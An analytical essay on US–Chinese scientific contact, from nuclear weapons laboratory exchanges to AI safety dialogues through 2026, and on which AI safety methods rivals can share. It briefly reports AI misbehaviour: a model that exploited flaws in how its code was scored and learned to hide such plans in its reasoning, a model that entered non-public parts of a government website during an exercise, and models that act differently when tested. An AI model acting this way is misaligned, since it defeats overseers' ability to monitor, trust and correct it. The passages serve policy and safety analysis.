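The Americans gained much intelligence from the contact. Di Capua says the visits of the 1980s had no specific purpose beyond learning about a program the United States knew poorly. A generation of Western-trained Chinese weapons scientists was then handing over to people the Americans had never heard of, and the visits let the Americans meet these successors. They also saw the test site, brought back rock from it, and heard enough to suspect that China's warheads had safety weaknesses. Hecker says they learned far more on the October 1994 trip than the United States had ever been told before.

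Panofsky assumed that Chinese officials questioned their scientists after visits to America, since American officials did the same with theirs. This makes exchanges politically fragile, because a government supports them partly for the information its own scientists bring home, but its critics call it spying when the other country's scientists do the same.

China's gains were less obvious and probably more valuable. Hecker argues that Chinese scientists cared more about how American laboratories worked than about particular weapons. They saw institutions that recruited from universities, did a lot of open research and tested their computer models against experiments. After China signed the test ban in 1996, the academy appears to have followed the American approach to maintaining weapons without testing them, which combines old test data, simulation and new experiments. It later founded its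 own graduate school, which had 1,266 students by December 2021 and was partly meant to pass on the older designers' tacit knowledge before it was lost.

Hecker offers this to correct the idea that China built its modern arsenal simply by stealing. But it also means that contact with American science overall helped a rival build better weapons, through habits and methods that no security officer would have classified. The 1990s program can account for only a small part of that help, because many more Chinese scientists learned these methods as students at American universities, and the Americans had described their approach to weapons maintenance in open publications.

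### Two conditions for a restart

The Chinese began canceling joint activities in February 1999, three months before the Cox Report was published. The test institute said that work on seismic monitoring would have to wait for a better time. Sha Zukang, the foreign ministry's head of arms control, withdrew from a meeting at Sandia because he thought a Chinese official's visit to a weapons laboratory would inflame feelings further. China then cut off contact between its weapons academy and the American laboratories, while Congress and government agencies in Washington also strongly discouraged contact.

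By late 2003 relations between the two governments had improved, and Linton Brooks, who headed the agency in charge of the American weapons laboratories, wrote to Beijing to propose resuming cooperation. General Qian wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. Brooks found that Bush administration officials would accept "legal" but not "mutually beneficial". After several attempts in 2005 and 2006, he told Hecker that the Chinese would just have to get over it.

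Hu Side explained to Hecker that Qian would not give way because the Cox Report had hurt the Chinese scientists as well. The Chinese media repeated its accusations widely, and much of the public concluded that the country's celebrated bomb designers had copied the Americans. Even some of their friends and relatives seemed to believe it. The government tried to restore their reputation with a gala and medals. These men saw an official statement that the exchange had been honest as a matter of personal honor.

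But the right letter might not have restored much. Hu told Hecker in 2004 that only about 100 of the academy's 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related subjects. The academy wanted joint work in basic science, which the US government had refused even before the scandal. Hu also said government officials would have to play a key role in any future cooperation.

By then the academy was also working with Russian weapons specialists, who had visited Mianyang in May 1993 to help calibrate pressure sensors of a kind used in weapons research. The academy's president still referred to a continuing friendship with the Russian laboratories in June 2020, when he sent them medical supplies during the pandemic. Hecker's evidence is limited to scattered Russian sources and remarks by colleagues, but it suggests that this cooperation dealt mainly with science relevant to weapons.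 American caution limited what the United States taught China and learned from it, but China still had experienced help from Russia.

### Civilian channels

Cooperation survived where weapons scientists were not in charge. American laboratories and Chinese civilian agencies held another demonstration of material security in 2005. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, they improved protection at 11 facilities with radioactive sources and removed thousands of other sources that terrorists might have used. In 2011 the two governments agreed to build a nuclear security training center in Beijing, and it opened in March 2016.

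Hecker, who had moved to Stanford University in 2005, resumed contact with the weapons academy through a series of workshops. He and Larry Brandt ran them from 2014 to 2020 with the academy's strategic studies center and other Chinese institutes. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker 2023) describes the workshops. American foundations paid for most of the work, and a program at the US Naval Postgraduate School contributed at the start. China had restricted its scientists' foreign travel after 2013, so most of the meetings took place at Stanford's center at Peking University.

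The workshops began with nuclear terrorism, including smuggled material and "dirty bombs", which spread radioactivity with ordinary explosives. Hecker's Chinese colleagues had told him in 2004 that nuclear terrorism was mainly a foreign problem, and it had taken several visits to change their minds. In 2016 and 2017 the participants worked through imagined attacks in tabletop exercises designed to involve younger specialists. The workshops then turned to North Korea. Hecker had visited its nuclear sites, and the Chinese participants could compare what he had seen with the early years of their own program.

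The organizers largely avoided the problem of technology transfer by discussing threats and what a security system should be able to do, and leaving each country to build its own. They reasoned that China could by then make any equipment it considered essential. This approach limited what an American could give away, though it also made the workshops' effect hard to measure. Both sides reported what they had learned to their governments. Hecker says he briefed every administration from George W. Bush's to Joe Biden's on North Korea, and that his assessments had little impact on policy.

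The pandemic stopped the workshops in early 2020. Hecker believes American cooperation since the 1980s greatly improved security at all of China's nuclear sites, including the military ones, which could learn from the civilian institutes. In the same history, he admits that the Americans are not sure how much the military sites adopted, because they lost direct contact after 1999. His claim is well supported for the civilian sites, where Americans helped with the work and could return to see it.

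In 2026, Hecker described technical cooperation with China on military nuclear matters as essentially nonexistent. He was reminded of the Cox Report by a recent congressional report that accused the Energy Department of letting research partnerships strengthen China's military. When American and Chinese specialists met at the Beijing training center that July, they did so as private participants in a Track 2 dialogue.

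## Meetings between Western and Chinese AI researchers since 2023

American and Chinese weapons scientists have had little technical contact since 1999, but AI researchers from the two countries have met regularly since 2023. Almost all of the contact on AI consists of discussion. Scientists discuss what AI systems should never do, policy experts discuss what governments might agree on, and since 2024 the governments themselves have occasionally discussed AI.

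### Four statements by scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) produced the "red lines" statement of March 2024. Its *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists four meetings, the last in July 2025, so the series may not have met in 2026.

| Place and date | Prominent participants | What the signatories wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell | Developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety |
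| Beijing, March 2024 | Yao, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton | No AI system that copies or improves itself without human approval, seeks power, deceives its makers or helps people build weapons of mass destruction |
| Venice, September 2024 | Yao, Hinton | Proof from developers that their systems will not cross these lines, plans for emergencies, and research on how states could verify each other's claims |
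| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | Yao, Hinton | International cooperation against misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend |

Yao is a theoretical computer scientist who heads institutes at Tsinghua University in Beijing and in Shanghai. According to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page by the American research group FAR.AI, he signed the first three statements and took part in the fourth meeting. The dialogues therefore have some of the continuity that let Pugwash participants return to an argument year after year.

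The Venice proposals are the most detailed. As Gardels presents them, developers would have to show their own country's authorities that the systems they build or deploy will not cross the red lines. Experts and safety authorities would set up incident reporting, draw up contingency plans and maintain an up-to-date list of verified safety practices. States could enforce the standards by closing their markets to anyone who ignored them.

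This plan avoids a serious obstacle because Chinese and American companies would each open their records to their own country's officials, and neither would have to show its models to a rival state. But each government would then have to take the other's word for the result. American officials faced a similar problem at the Russian warhead plants, where they refused to accept certificates and videotapes in place of a visit. The Venice signatories wanted research on verification for this reason, but that research will be of little use unless governments adopt the rest of the plan.

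Each meeting has ended with a public statement, whereas the most useful part of a Pugwash conference was usually private. A public statement gives officials on either side a text they can cite without admitting that they got the idea from foreigners. But its wording tends to be general, because everyone who signs it has to defend it at home.

### Policy experts and company staff

Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy takes part in the older Track 2 dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua, and its staff also publish their own proposals. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China, summarizes several of these proposals.

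Xiao Qian, the center's deputy director, wrote in May 2026 that a sweeping agreement was unrealistic. She recommended narrow subjects where both countries clearly face the same risk, such as methods of testing models, shared terminology and ways to communicate about incidents. She also suggested that the two sides run exercises simulating an AI emergency, together or separately. Her colleague Sun Chenghao was more ambitious. He wanted Washington and Beijing to turn their understanding on human control of nuclear weapons into detailed rules, and other nuclear powers to join it, but he thought a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic.

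Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in July and October 2023, the Financial Times reported in January 2024. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions, so the Western developers were talking mostly to academics and advisers rather than to their Chinese competitors.

### Few people who train models

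A few Chinese developers have taken part. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence helped host the 2024 meeting, and executives from Zhipu and ByteDance were involved and signed the meeting's statement. But most of the Chinese participants whose names are public are professors, heads of institutes or former officials.

Speakers from China at a December 2026 forum in Hong Kong had similar backgrounds. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (2026), which relays reporting by the South China Morning Post, names three of them. Gao Wen directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, which does technical research, and sits on a national advisory committee on AI. Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance, and Gong Ke, who runs an institute that studies China's AI strategy, work mainly on policy.

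People like these are well placed to influence the Chinese government, as Topchiev was in Moscow in 1958. They are less able to explain what a company's engineers do when a new model behaves badly in testing, and they can't order the engineers to act differently. Xue warned in Hong Kong that even the companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it, and a professor who sees the model only after its release is likely to know less.

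Which participants are most useful depends on the purpose of the meeting. An adviser with access to the leadership is probably more useful than a programmer for reaching an agreement between governments. Developing a common way of testing models requires the people who run the tests, much as the work on Russian plutonium required people who knew the storage buildings.

### Government talks, from Geneva to Washington

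The first official US–Chinese talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that the American side brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, but the Chinese side brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. These rules keep China from buying the most advanced American chips. In Singer's view, the talks made no meaningful progress.

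In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue* presents this as a product of the Geneva talks, which conflicts with Singer's judgment that the talks failed. The only public evidence for the link is that the agreement came six months after the talks. The American government had already adopted human control as policy in 2022, so it gave up nothing by agreeing. The agreement still has some value, because each leader would now find it harder to defend a system that broke the rule.

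The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks until 2026. President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May that year, and he and Xi agreed to set up a government dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said it would aim to stop "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals, from getting powerful models. He expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks.

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York during trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) devotes one sentence to the AI discussion, after three paragraphs on trade. China's commerce ministry called the discussion the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

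Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. They agreed on a continuing dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due by November, and on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term (The Korea Times 2026, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*). But the US government calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's foreign ministry calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

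At a dinner in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next exchange to compare good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping humans in charge of them, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by Russia's state news agency, Sputnik. These topics are close to what Singer and Xiao had recommended in May. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not list these topics.

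### The exchange due in November

It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that both governments had confirmed it for the 27th and were preparing it through the trade mechanism. But in December The Free Press Journal described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. It added that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen, where leaders of the Asia-Pacific economies had met on 18 and 19 November. If the two sides did meet on the 27th, they have not published any results.

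Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that "no major military operation" should begin without a person involved. This agreement covers much more than the nuclear statement of 2024, since armies also use AI to pick out objects in drone footage, analyze intelligence and assess threats.

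However, the evidence for the agreement is weak. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that it did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems, according to the Czech news site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (2026). The leaders did put another commitment in writing that day, joining Russia's Vladimir Putin in a declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). The lack of a similar text on AI suggests that at least one side did not want to be held to the agreement.

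Neither government has explained what human involvement means. A commander might approve a whole operation and then let the software choose each target, or might have to confirm every strike. Wars would be fought very differently under these two arrangements, but both would fit Bessent's description.

Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what the guardrails would cover or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

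### Effects on laboratories

The best evidence of change in a Chinese laboratory comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has developed its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said its results resembled his company's. Singer cites this to show that Chinese researchers now take such risks seriously, which would make a government dialogue more productive than the one in 2024.

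The similarity is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the meetings had an effect. Western developers and researchers publish a good deal about how they test models, and a Chinese team could have learned the methods from their papers or become worried about its own models independently. Crediting the meetings would require evidence that someone brought an idea home and that the laboratory changed a procedure because of it. No public account describes this happening, though private talks might leave little record of it.

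There is clearer evidence that the meetings have not produced agreement on slowing AI development. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow the most advanced work, and Sam Altman of OpenAI backed him. Both later said that their companies had slowed internal development, which Altman said was a real competitive disadvantage. The speakers in Hong Kong were unwilling to follow them. Gao said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not hold back progress over any single worry. Gong objected to letting powerful people with vested interests set the pace.

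Gao and Gong still supported some safety rules. Gao was willing to restrict systems that could exceed the limits of their design or rewrite their own goals, a position similar to the red lines of 2024. Gong wanted mandatory incident reporting and compared AI with civil aviation, where strict rules have not stopped innovation. After three years of meetings, some senior people on both sides describe the danger in similar terms but disagree about whether to slow down because of it.

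### Effects on governments

No public rule in either country can be traced to the scientists' statements. China had no comprehensive AI law by December 2026, although Beijing said in May that it was speeding up work on one. Trump says the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", which is hard to reconcile with the Venice proposal for states to close their markets to developers who break global standards.

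The meetings more plausibly influenced the incident channel. Xiao and Cai Cuihong of Fudan University both publicly recommended such a channel in May 2026, and the two presidents agreed to one in September. Also in September, two participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. The timing suggests influence as strongly as it did for Pugwash's sealed seismic stations in 1962.

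This evidence has the same weakness. Hotlines between rival states are a familiar idea, and officials who remembered the Cold War had little need for a professor to suggest one. The timing supports, at most, the claim that Track 2 participants kept the proposal under discussion and worked out some of the details. If they did, their influence should appear in the definitions and procedures, which the governments have not yet published.

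EconoTimes reports that public materials do not say who would staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what either side should do after a warning. These details will determine whether the channel is useful. EconoTimes also mentions OpenAI's statement that during an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. This case would test any definition of a reportable incident. An American official might see no reason to tell Beijing about it, while a Chinese official might want to know at once because such a model could enter a Chinese system next.

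### The case against the talks

Skeptics say the official talks are largely for show, and they have plenty of evidence. Since May, the governments have announced a dialogue, a channel, an understanding on military AI and joint guardrails, but they have not published working rules for any of them. Such announcements let both leaders look responsible without giving anything up. They may even do harm if people believe that somebody is managing the risk.

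The other charge is that China uses safety talks to get American chips. Its diplomats pressed for access to them in 2024. On 12 November 2026 a China Daily editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险*, accused Washington of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports to China. The choice of forum makes a bargain easier to imagine, because Bessent and He negotiate about tariffs as well as AI. Singer, who favors dialogue, thinks Washington should refuse any deal that exchanges chips for promises about safety.

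So far, China does not seem to have gained much this way. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department tightened the limits on advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centers abroad. China could still buy Nvidia's H200, one tier below the company's best chip, with a license. Bessent said China had ordered few because it was building its own chips. If he is right, chips may motivate China less than in 2024, though the editorial suggests they still matter.

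Chinese skeptics suspect the Americans of using safety to stay ahead. Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Bessent has largely confirmed this. He said American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were already using in cyberattacks. Cai insists that China will not accept a passive role in a risk assessment system that the United States alone has designed.

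These suspicions do not rule out a common interest. The Soviet Union also suspected, partly correctly, that American arguments served American interests, but it later accepted limits on missile defense. In AI, the clearest shared danger is probably misuse by people whom neither government controls. A criminal group with a powerful model could attack Chinese banks as easily as American ones. In May, Bessent said the purpose of the dialogue was to address such misuse, and Xiao warned about the same danger that week, particularly in cyberattacks and biology.

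### Contact before a crisis

Supporters of the meetings answer that rivals cannot create useful contacts during an emergency. RAND bases this argument on the nuclear record, and the history of the Russian laboratory program supports it, since some participants in the program had already met during the joint tests of 1988. Early talks may therefore be worthwhile even if outsiders see no results. But this defense would excuse almost any unproductive meeting unless supporters can say what the meetings would enable participants to do in a crisis.

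A malfunction could look like an attack, as Xiao warned. If an AI agent developed by a Chinese company broke into an American power company's computers, American officials would urgently want to know whether somebody in China had ordered it. A Tsinghua professor they had known for years could tell them whom to call and whether a public denial sounded routine, but he could not examine the developer's logs to find out what the agent had done. For that, the Americans would need a contact inside the developer, or a Chinese official with the authority and technical staff to get an answer quickly.

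The official contacts have not lasted long enough to provide continuity. More than two years passed between the Geneva talks and the New York meeting, a new American administration took office, and trade negotiators took over the talks. Track 2 contacts have been more continuous, as the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua went on throughout. It is unknown whether either government would turn to the participants in that dialogue in an emergency.

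Published advice on running these talks starts with a narrow agenda. Singer would begin with how to test models for extreme risks, including how to organize a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem. He would limit what each side reveals and have the American government prepare with its own AI companies, while remembering that those companies have interests to protect. They know the systems best and can spot a question that would expose a commercial or military secret. This would be a technical version of the preparation American laboratories gave their staff before trips to China in the 1990s.

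Cai's conditions are mostly political. She wants both sides to give and receive, the agenda to stay on serious risks, and other countries to have a say. She also warns against treating all civilian AI and scientific exchange as a security problem. Her demand for reciprocity could be hard to meet, because a laboratory that is ahead in testing will usually have more to teach than to learn. The Shanghai laboratory's results make an equal exchange easier to imagine, since each side could bring findings for the other to check.

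For the incident channel, Gong recommends that the two countries first align their definitions of an AI accident and decide which accidents they must report. Specialists from both countries could draft most of this without revealing how their models work. They could then test the definitions on imagined cases, much as Hecker and Brandt's workshops did with nuclear terrorism. Gilad Abiri, in the Chinese business magazine Caixin (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026), proposes that the governments next discuss what a developer must do before releasing a system. This subject is harder because agreement would require companies to change how they work, so the talks would need people who know what happens before a release.

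## What AI safety knowledge can be shared without strengthening a rival

If Western and Chinese researchers start to discuss how developers test and train their models, both governments will want to know what a rival could do with the information. American officials faced the same question about locks for nuclear weapons. According to Jeffrey Ding, they shared locks that were simple enough to describe and withheld complex ones that only engineers who were used to working together could have passed on.

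### Why a lock is easier to share than a training method

Americans could explain the first permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons, without describing the weapons themselves, and the locks did not make the weapons more powerful. Fences and sensors were even easier to separate from warhead design.

Some AI safeguards are separate from the model they protect. For example, a company can put a filter between its chatbot and the public to block dangerous answers. The filter doesn't change the chatbot, and a rival who copied the filter would not get a better chatbot. Rules about which employees may copy a model's weights are also separate from the model.

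Methods for training a model to follow instructions, by contrast, cannot be shared without strengthening a rival, because the same procedure makes the model both safer and more useful. A language model fresh from its first round of training mostly continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers often correct this with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they will prefer, and the developer adjusts the main model's weights so that its answers score higher. If the raters prefer a refusal when someone asks for help with a crime, the model will refuse more often. But the raters also reward answers that are clear and do what the user asked, which is what customers pay for. RAND adds that the method could instill Communist Party ideology as easily as values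 that Americans support.

Safety research can also improve capabilities later, in unexpected ways. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study what happens inside a model, largely to find out whether it is safe. According to RAND, their discoveries have in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which are especially useful to Chinese developers who cannot buy the best American chips. Scalable oversight is research on how people or weaker models can supervise a more capable one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, similarly warns that a developer could use these oversight methods to build systems that people can no longer reliably monitor.

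RAND also worries more broadly that sharing safety techniques, the "seatbelts and brakes" of AI, could help Chinese organizations advance faster, and it concedes that some of the cooperation it recommends could have this effect. An army is more likely to use a model it can control, whatever method made it controllable. American officials had the same fear about sharing nuclear locks with Pakistan. This argument against cooperation goes too far, because it would rule out any safety help that worked.

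### Which research is safest to share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and 20 colleagues, 2025) grades four areas of AI safety work by four risks of cooperating with a rival. Cooperation could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, or improve the rival's in particular. It could expose secrets about something other than AI, such as weak points in a country's computer networks. It could also give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

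Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Protocols are written procedures and standards, and infrastructure is shared equipment and software for safety research. Evaluations measure what a model can do and how it behaves.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
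|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols get the lowest risk grades because writing them mostly means organizing what all sides already know. Verification also gets low grades, since it checks a claim somebody has already made and need not uncover anything new. Bucknall and colleagues compare verification to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over each other's territory with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Infrastructure is riskier because computers bought for safety research can also train a harmful model.

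Evaluations carry a less obvious risk because the techniques testers use to find the most a model can do may also improve it in ordinary use. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. A good test of a dangerous ability also lets anyone who wants that ability measure their progress toward it.

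Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols may be the areas that suit rivals best, without advising against the other two. Their grades are judgments, and they all work at Western institutions. A Chinese engineer who had to explain his company's hardware to American inspectors might well give verification a worse grade. They also say that they did not study the benefits of each area. That omission matters most for protocols, because writing down what everyone knows is safe partly because it transfers little knowledge. It can help two sides agree on what they expect of each other, but it won't teach a laboratory how to make a model safer.

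RAND is more cautious and suggests the United States may do best to avoid technical matters altogether. It prefers topics like risk-management procedures, the thresholds at which a model's behavior should cause alarm, and how to run a government safety institute. It also recommends discussing incident reporting, a subject on which Americans might learn more than they teach. When RAND published this advice in January 2025, all three of China's regulations on AI systems required some form of incident reporting, while American officials and experts were still discussing the idea.

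More than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore that April. The meeting's report, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann, Casper and colleagues, 2025), is more permissive. It describes "areas of mutual interest", research and information that developers would benefit from sharing even with competitors. Its model is aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but cooperate on safety information and standards. The areas include risk thresholds, records of serious incidents, some verification methods and studies of how well companies manage risk. Some testing for dangerous capabilities is also included, since a country that finds that a new system is useful to criminals has good reason to warn others. The report adds that techniques for bringing out more dangerous capabilities could be too sensitive to share.

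RAND and the two groups of researchers therefore all accept cooperation on incident reporting and risk management, but disagree about technical work. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the sources were independent, because the Singapore report cites Bucknall and colleagues for the idea of mutual interest, and Yoshua Bengio and Sören Mindermann worked on both documents. The Singapore process does add Chinese participants. The 2025 list of contributors includes people from Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other state-backed institutions, but nobody from a Chinese technology company. The 2026 list includes one person each from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group. Their involvement suggests that the companies saw little harm in the subject, although it does not commit the companies to anything.

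### Three methods, two tests

Broad areas such as "evaluations" include both work that is safe to share and work that is risky to share, so examining particular methods is more useful. Two tests follow from the nuclear cases: how much tacit knowledge a method requires, and how closely it is tied to the model. Explaining a closely tied method may mean explaining or improving the model itself. The grades in the table are the author's own.

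| Method | Tacit knowledge needed | Tie to the system | What a rival could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common format for reporting incidents | Low | Low | Almost nothing from the form; possibly something from a completed report |
| A method for testing dangerous capabilities | Moderate to high | Moderate | Specialist knowledge in the tasks, and ways to get more out of a model |
| A training method for alignment | High | High | A more useful model |

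**The incident format** could be a one-page form for recording which model was involved, what it did, what harm followed and how the developer responded. Anyone can copy the form, and it reveals nothing about how a model works. As Bucknall and colleagues point out, the partners would still have to agree on definitions and on who should receive which details. Judging borderline cases would take some experience. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl 2024) suggested an agreement on AI incidents modeled on the US–Soviet accidents agreement of 1971. The channel that the two presidents accepted in 2026 would need such a format.

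Sharing completed reports requires more care than sharing the blank form, because a full account of how an AI agent got past a security control also shows others how to do it. The partners could exchange a short notice immediately and hold back the technical details until somebody has fixed the flaw.

In a **capability test**, testers give a model tasks that stand in for a harmful activity, try to get its best performance and compare the score with a threshold. Rivals could share the threshold and the rules for reporting a score almost as safely as an incident form. The tasks are more sensitive, because in fields such as weapons or cyberattacks they may contain expert knowledge. The techniques for raising the score are also sensitive, because they may help make models more capable. The test is only moderately tied to a particular system, since testers can give the same tasks to many models.

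The skill needed to run such a test is harder to write down. The 2026 Singapore Consensus says the result may depend heavily on the setup, including the tools and amount of memory the testers give the model. Some recent models can also recognize a test and behave differently during it. An experienced tester is better at telling whether a low score means the model lacks the ability or the test failed to reveal it. People learn this skill mostly by running tests together, which is also when they are most likely to reveal something a rival could use.

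Both Singapore reports describe a possible compromise in which the tester cannot see the model's weights and the developer cannot see the test. A Chinese institute could then examine an American model, or the reverse, without either side handing over its secrets. But the engineers would learn little from each other, so this approach would work better for getting a trustworthy result than for teaching a partner how to test.

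**The alignment method.** Reinforcement learning from human feedback does badly on both tests. The method works by changing the model's weights, so it cannot be separated from the model. Developers also need judgment to choose examples, instruct the raters and notice when a model is earning high ratings without doing the task. A joint project to improve the method would probably help both partners build better products.

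A warning about the method is much easier to share. The 2025 Singapore Consensus describes a model that found flaws in how its programming work was scored and wrote in its reasoning that it would exploit them. When the developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to disguise them. Punishing a model for what it writes in its reasoning can therefore make the reasoning useless for detecting such plans. This warning takes one sentence to explain and would not make a rival's model more capable. It is similar to the "negative guidance" that American scientists gave the French.

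### Open papers and open models

That warning is already public, as is much AI safety research. Nuclear weapons designers worked in secret, so a meeting could be the only way to learn how the other side thought about a problem. A Chinese engineer can already read about how to train models with human feedback, so an American who refuses to discuss the published basics at a conference doesn't keep them from China.

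Secrecy can still protect findings that nobody has published. RAND accepts that China's skilled researchers would probably discover most of these themselves, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. This is a reason to keep conversations close to the published literature.

Several leading Chinese developers also release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The 2026 Singapore Consensus estimates that the best open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. A Western researcher can therefore examine an advanced Chinese model in detail without visiting China or asking permission. Americans could not examine Soviet warheads this way. Chinese researchers have less access to leading American models, because the companies that make them mostly keep the weights secret.

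Open release also reduces the value of the safeguards that are easiest to share. Someone who downloads a model can run it without the filter the developer uses on its own service. Training the model to refuse harmful requests is not much better protection. The 2025 Singapore Consensus reports that a few dozen steps of further training on harmful data can often undo efforts to make such safeguards resist tampering.

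According to the 2026 report, keeping dangerous material out of the training data is currently the safeguard that is hardest to remove after release. This method is closely tied to the system, but it leaves the model with less knowledge, so it poses less risk of spillover than human feedback does. It would therefore be a good subject for cooperation with developers of open models. The partners would have to discuss it in general terms, because a detailed list of what to remove would also show which material is dangerous.

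### What contact adds to papers

Direct contact is most useful for learning what does not appear in print. Researchers seldom publish failed experiments in full. Bucknall and colleagues note that public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so they miss whatever companies have kept to themselves. Regular contact can also save time. Los Alamos might have bought a Soviet magnetic-field generator instead of copying it if the two sides had been talking. Two laboratories also need to talk before they can adopt the same threshold or definition, because reading about a method does not commit anyone to using it.

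Joint authorship is the best evidence that researchers find contact worthwhile. Americans and Chinese write more research papers together than researchers from any other two countries. Bucknall and colleagues found that in AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as American researchers' most frequent foreign partner and has stayed ahead since, though they left out 2023 and 2024 because the figures were incomplete. Most AI safety research, however, came from Americans without foreign co-authors.

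These figures show that safety researchers in the two countries were working together without a special government program. They are weaker evidence that the collaboration made any model safer. Some co-authors may have been students and their former professors, who would have written together on any subject. A count of papers can't show whether a developer changed its practice after reading one.

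Scientific contact can speed up AI research in general. In 2015 a team at Microsoft Research Asia, the American company's lab in China, introduced deep residual networks, a way of building neural networks that greatly advanced the field. Anyone could use the published design, so both countries benefited. This was a success for scientific exchange, but it is also the kind of result that worries officials who want safety cooperation not to advance AI capabilities.

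A lack of knowledge may not be the main problem, however. The 2026 Singapore Consensus says that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods, and that companies need stronger incentives to use them. If a developer ignores a published safeguard because it is expensive or slows a release, a foreign scientist will probably change little by explaining it again. Contact is more promising when a laboratory wants to use a method but cannot get it to work.

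### Checking an agreement without seeing the weights

To check an agreement between them, states need to know what the other side actually does, and papers and friendly conversations are not enough for that. Suppose the two governments agreed to notify each other before anyone trained a model using more than a certain amount of computing power. To check this, an inspector would need a reliable record of how much computing each data center had done, but not the model's weights.

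In principle, the chips could provide that record. A chip with a built-in secret key could sign a statement of how much work it had done, and the inspector could check the signature. The 2026 Singapore Consensus considers such hardware an area of mutual interest because it could confirm, without exposing intellectual property, that a state or company had kept a promise. Researchers are also working on ways to prove that a published test result is accurate. For example, a developer could publish a digital fingerprint of its model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights but can't be used to reconstruct them. An inspector could then confirm that the model in use was the one that had passed the test.

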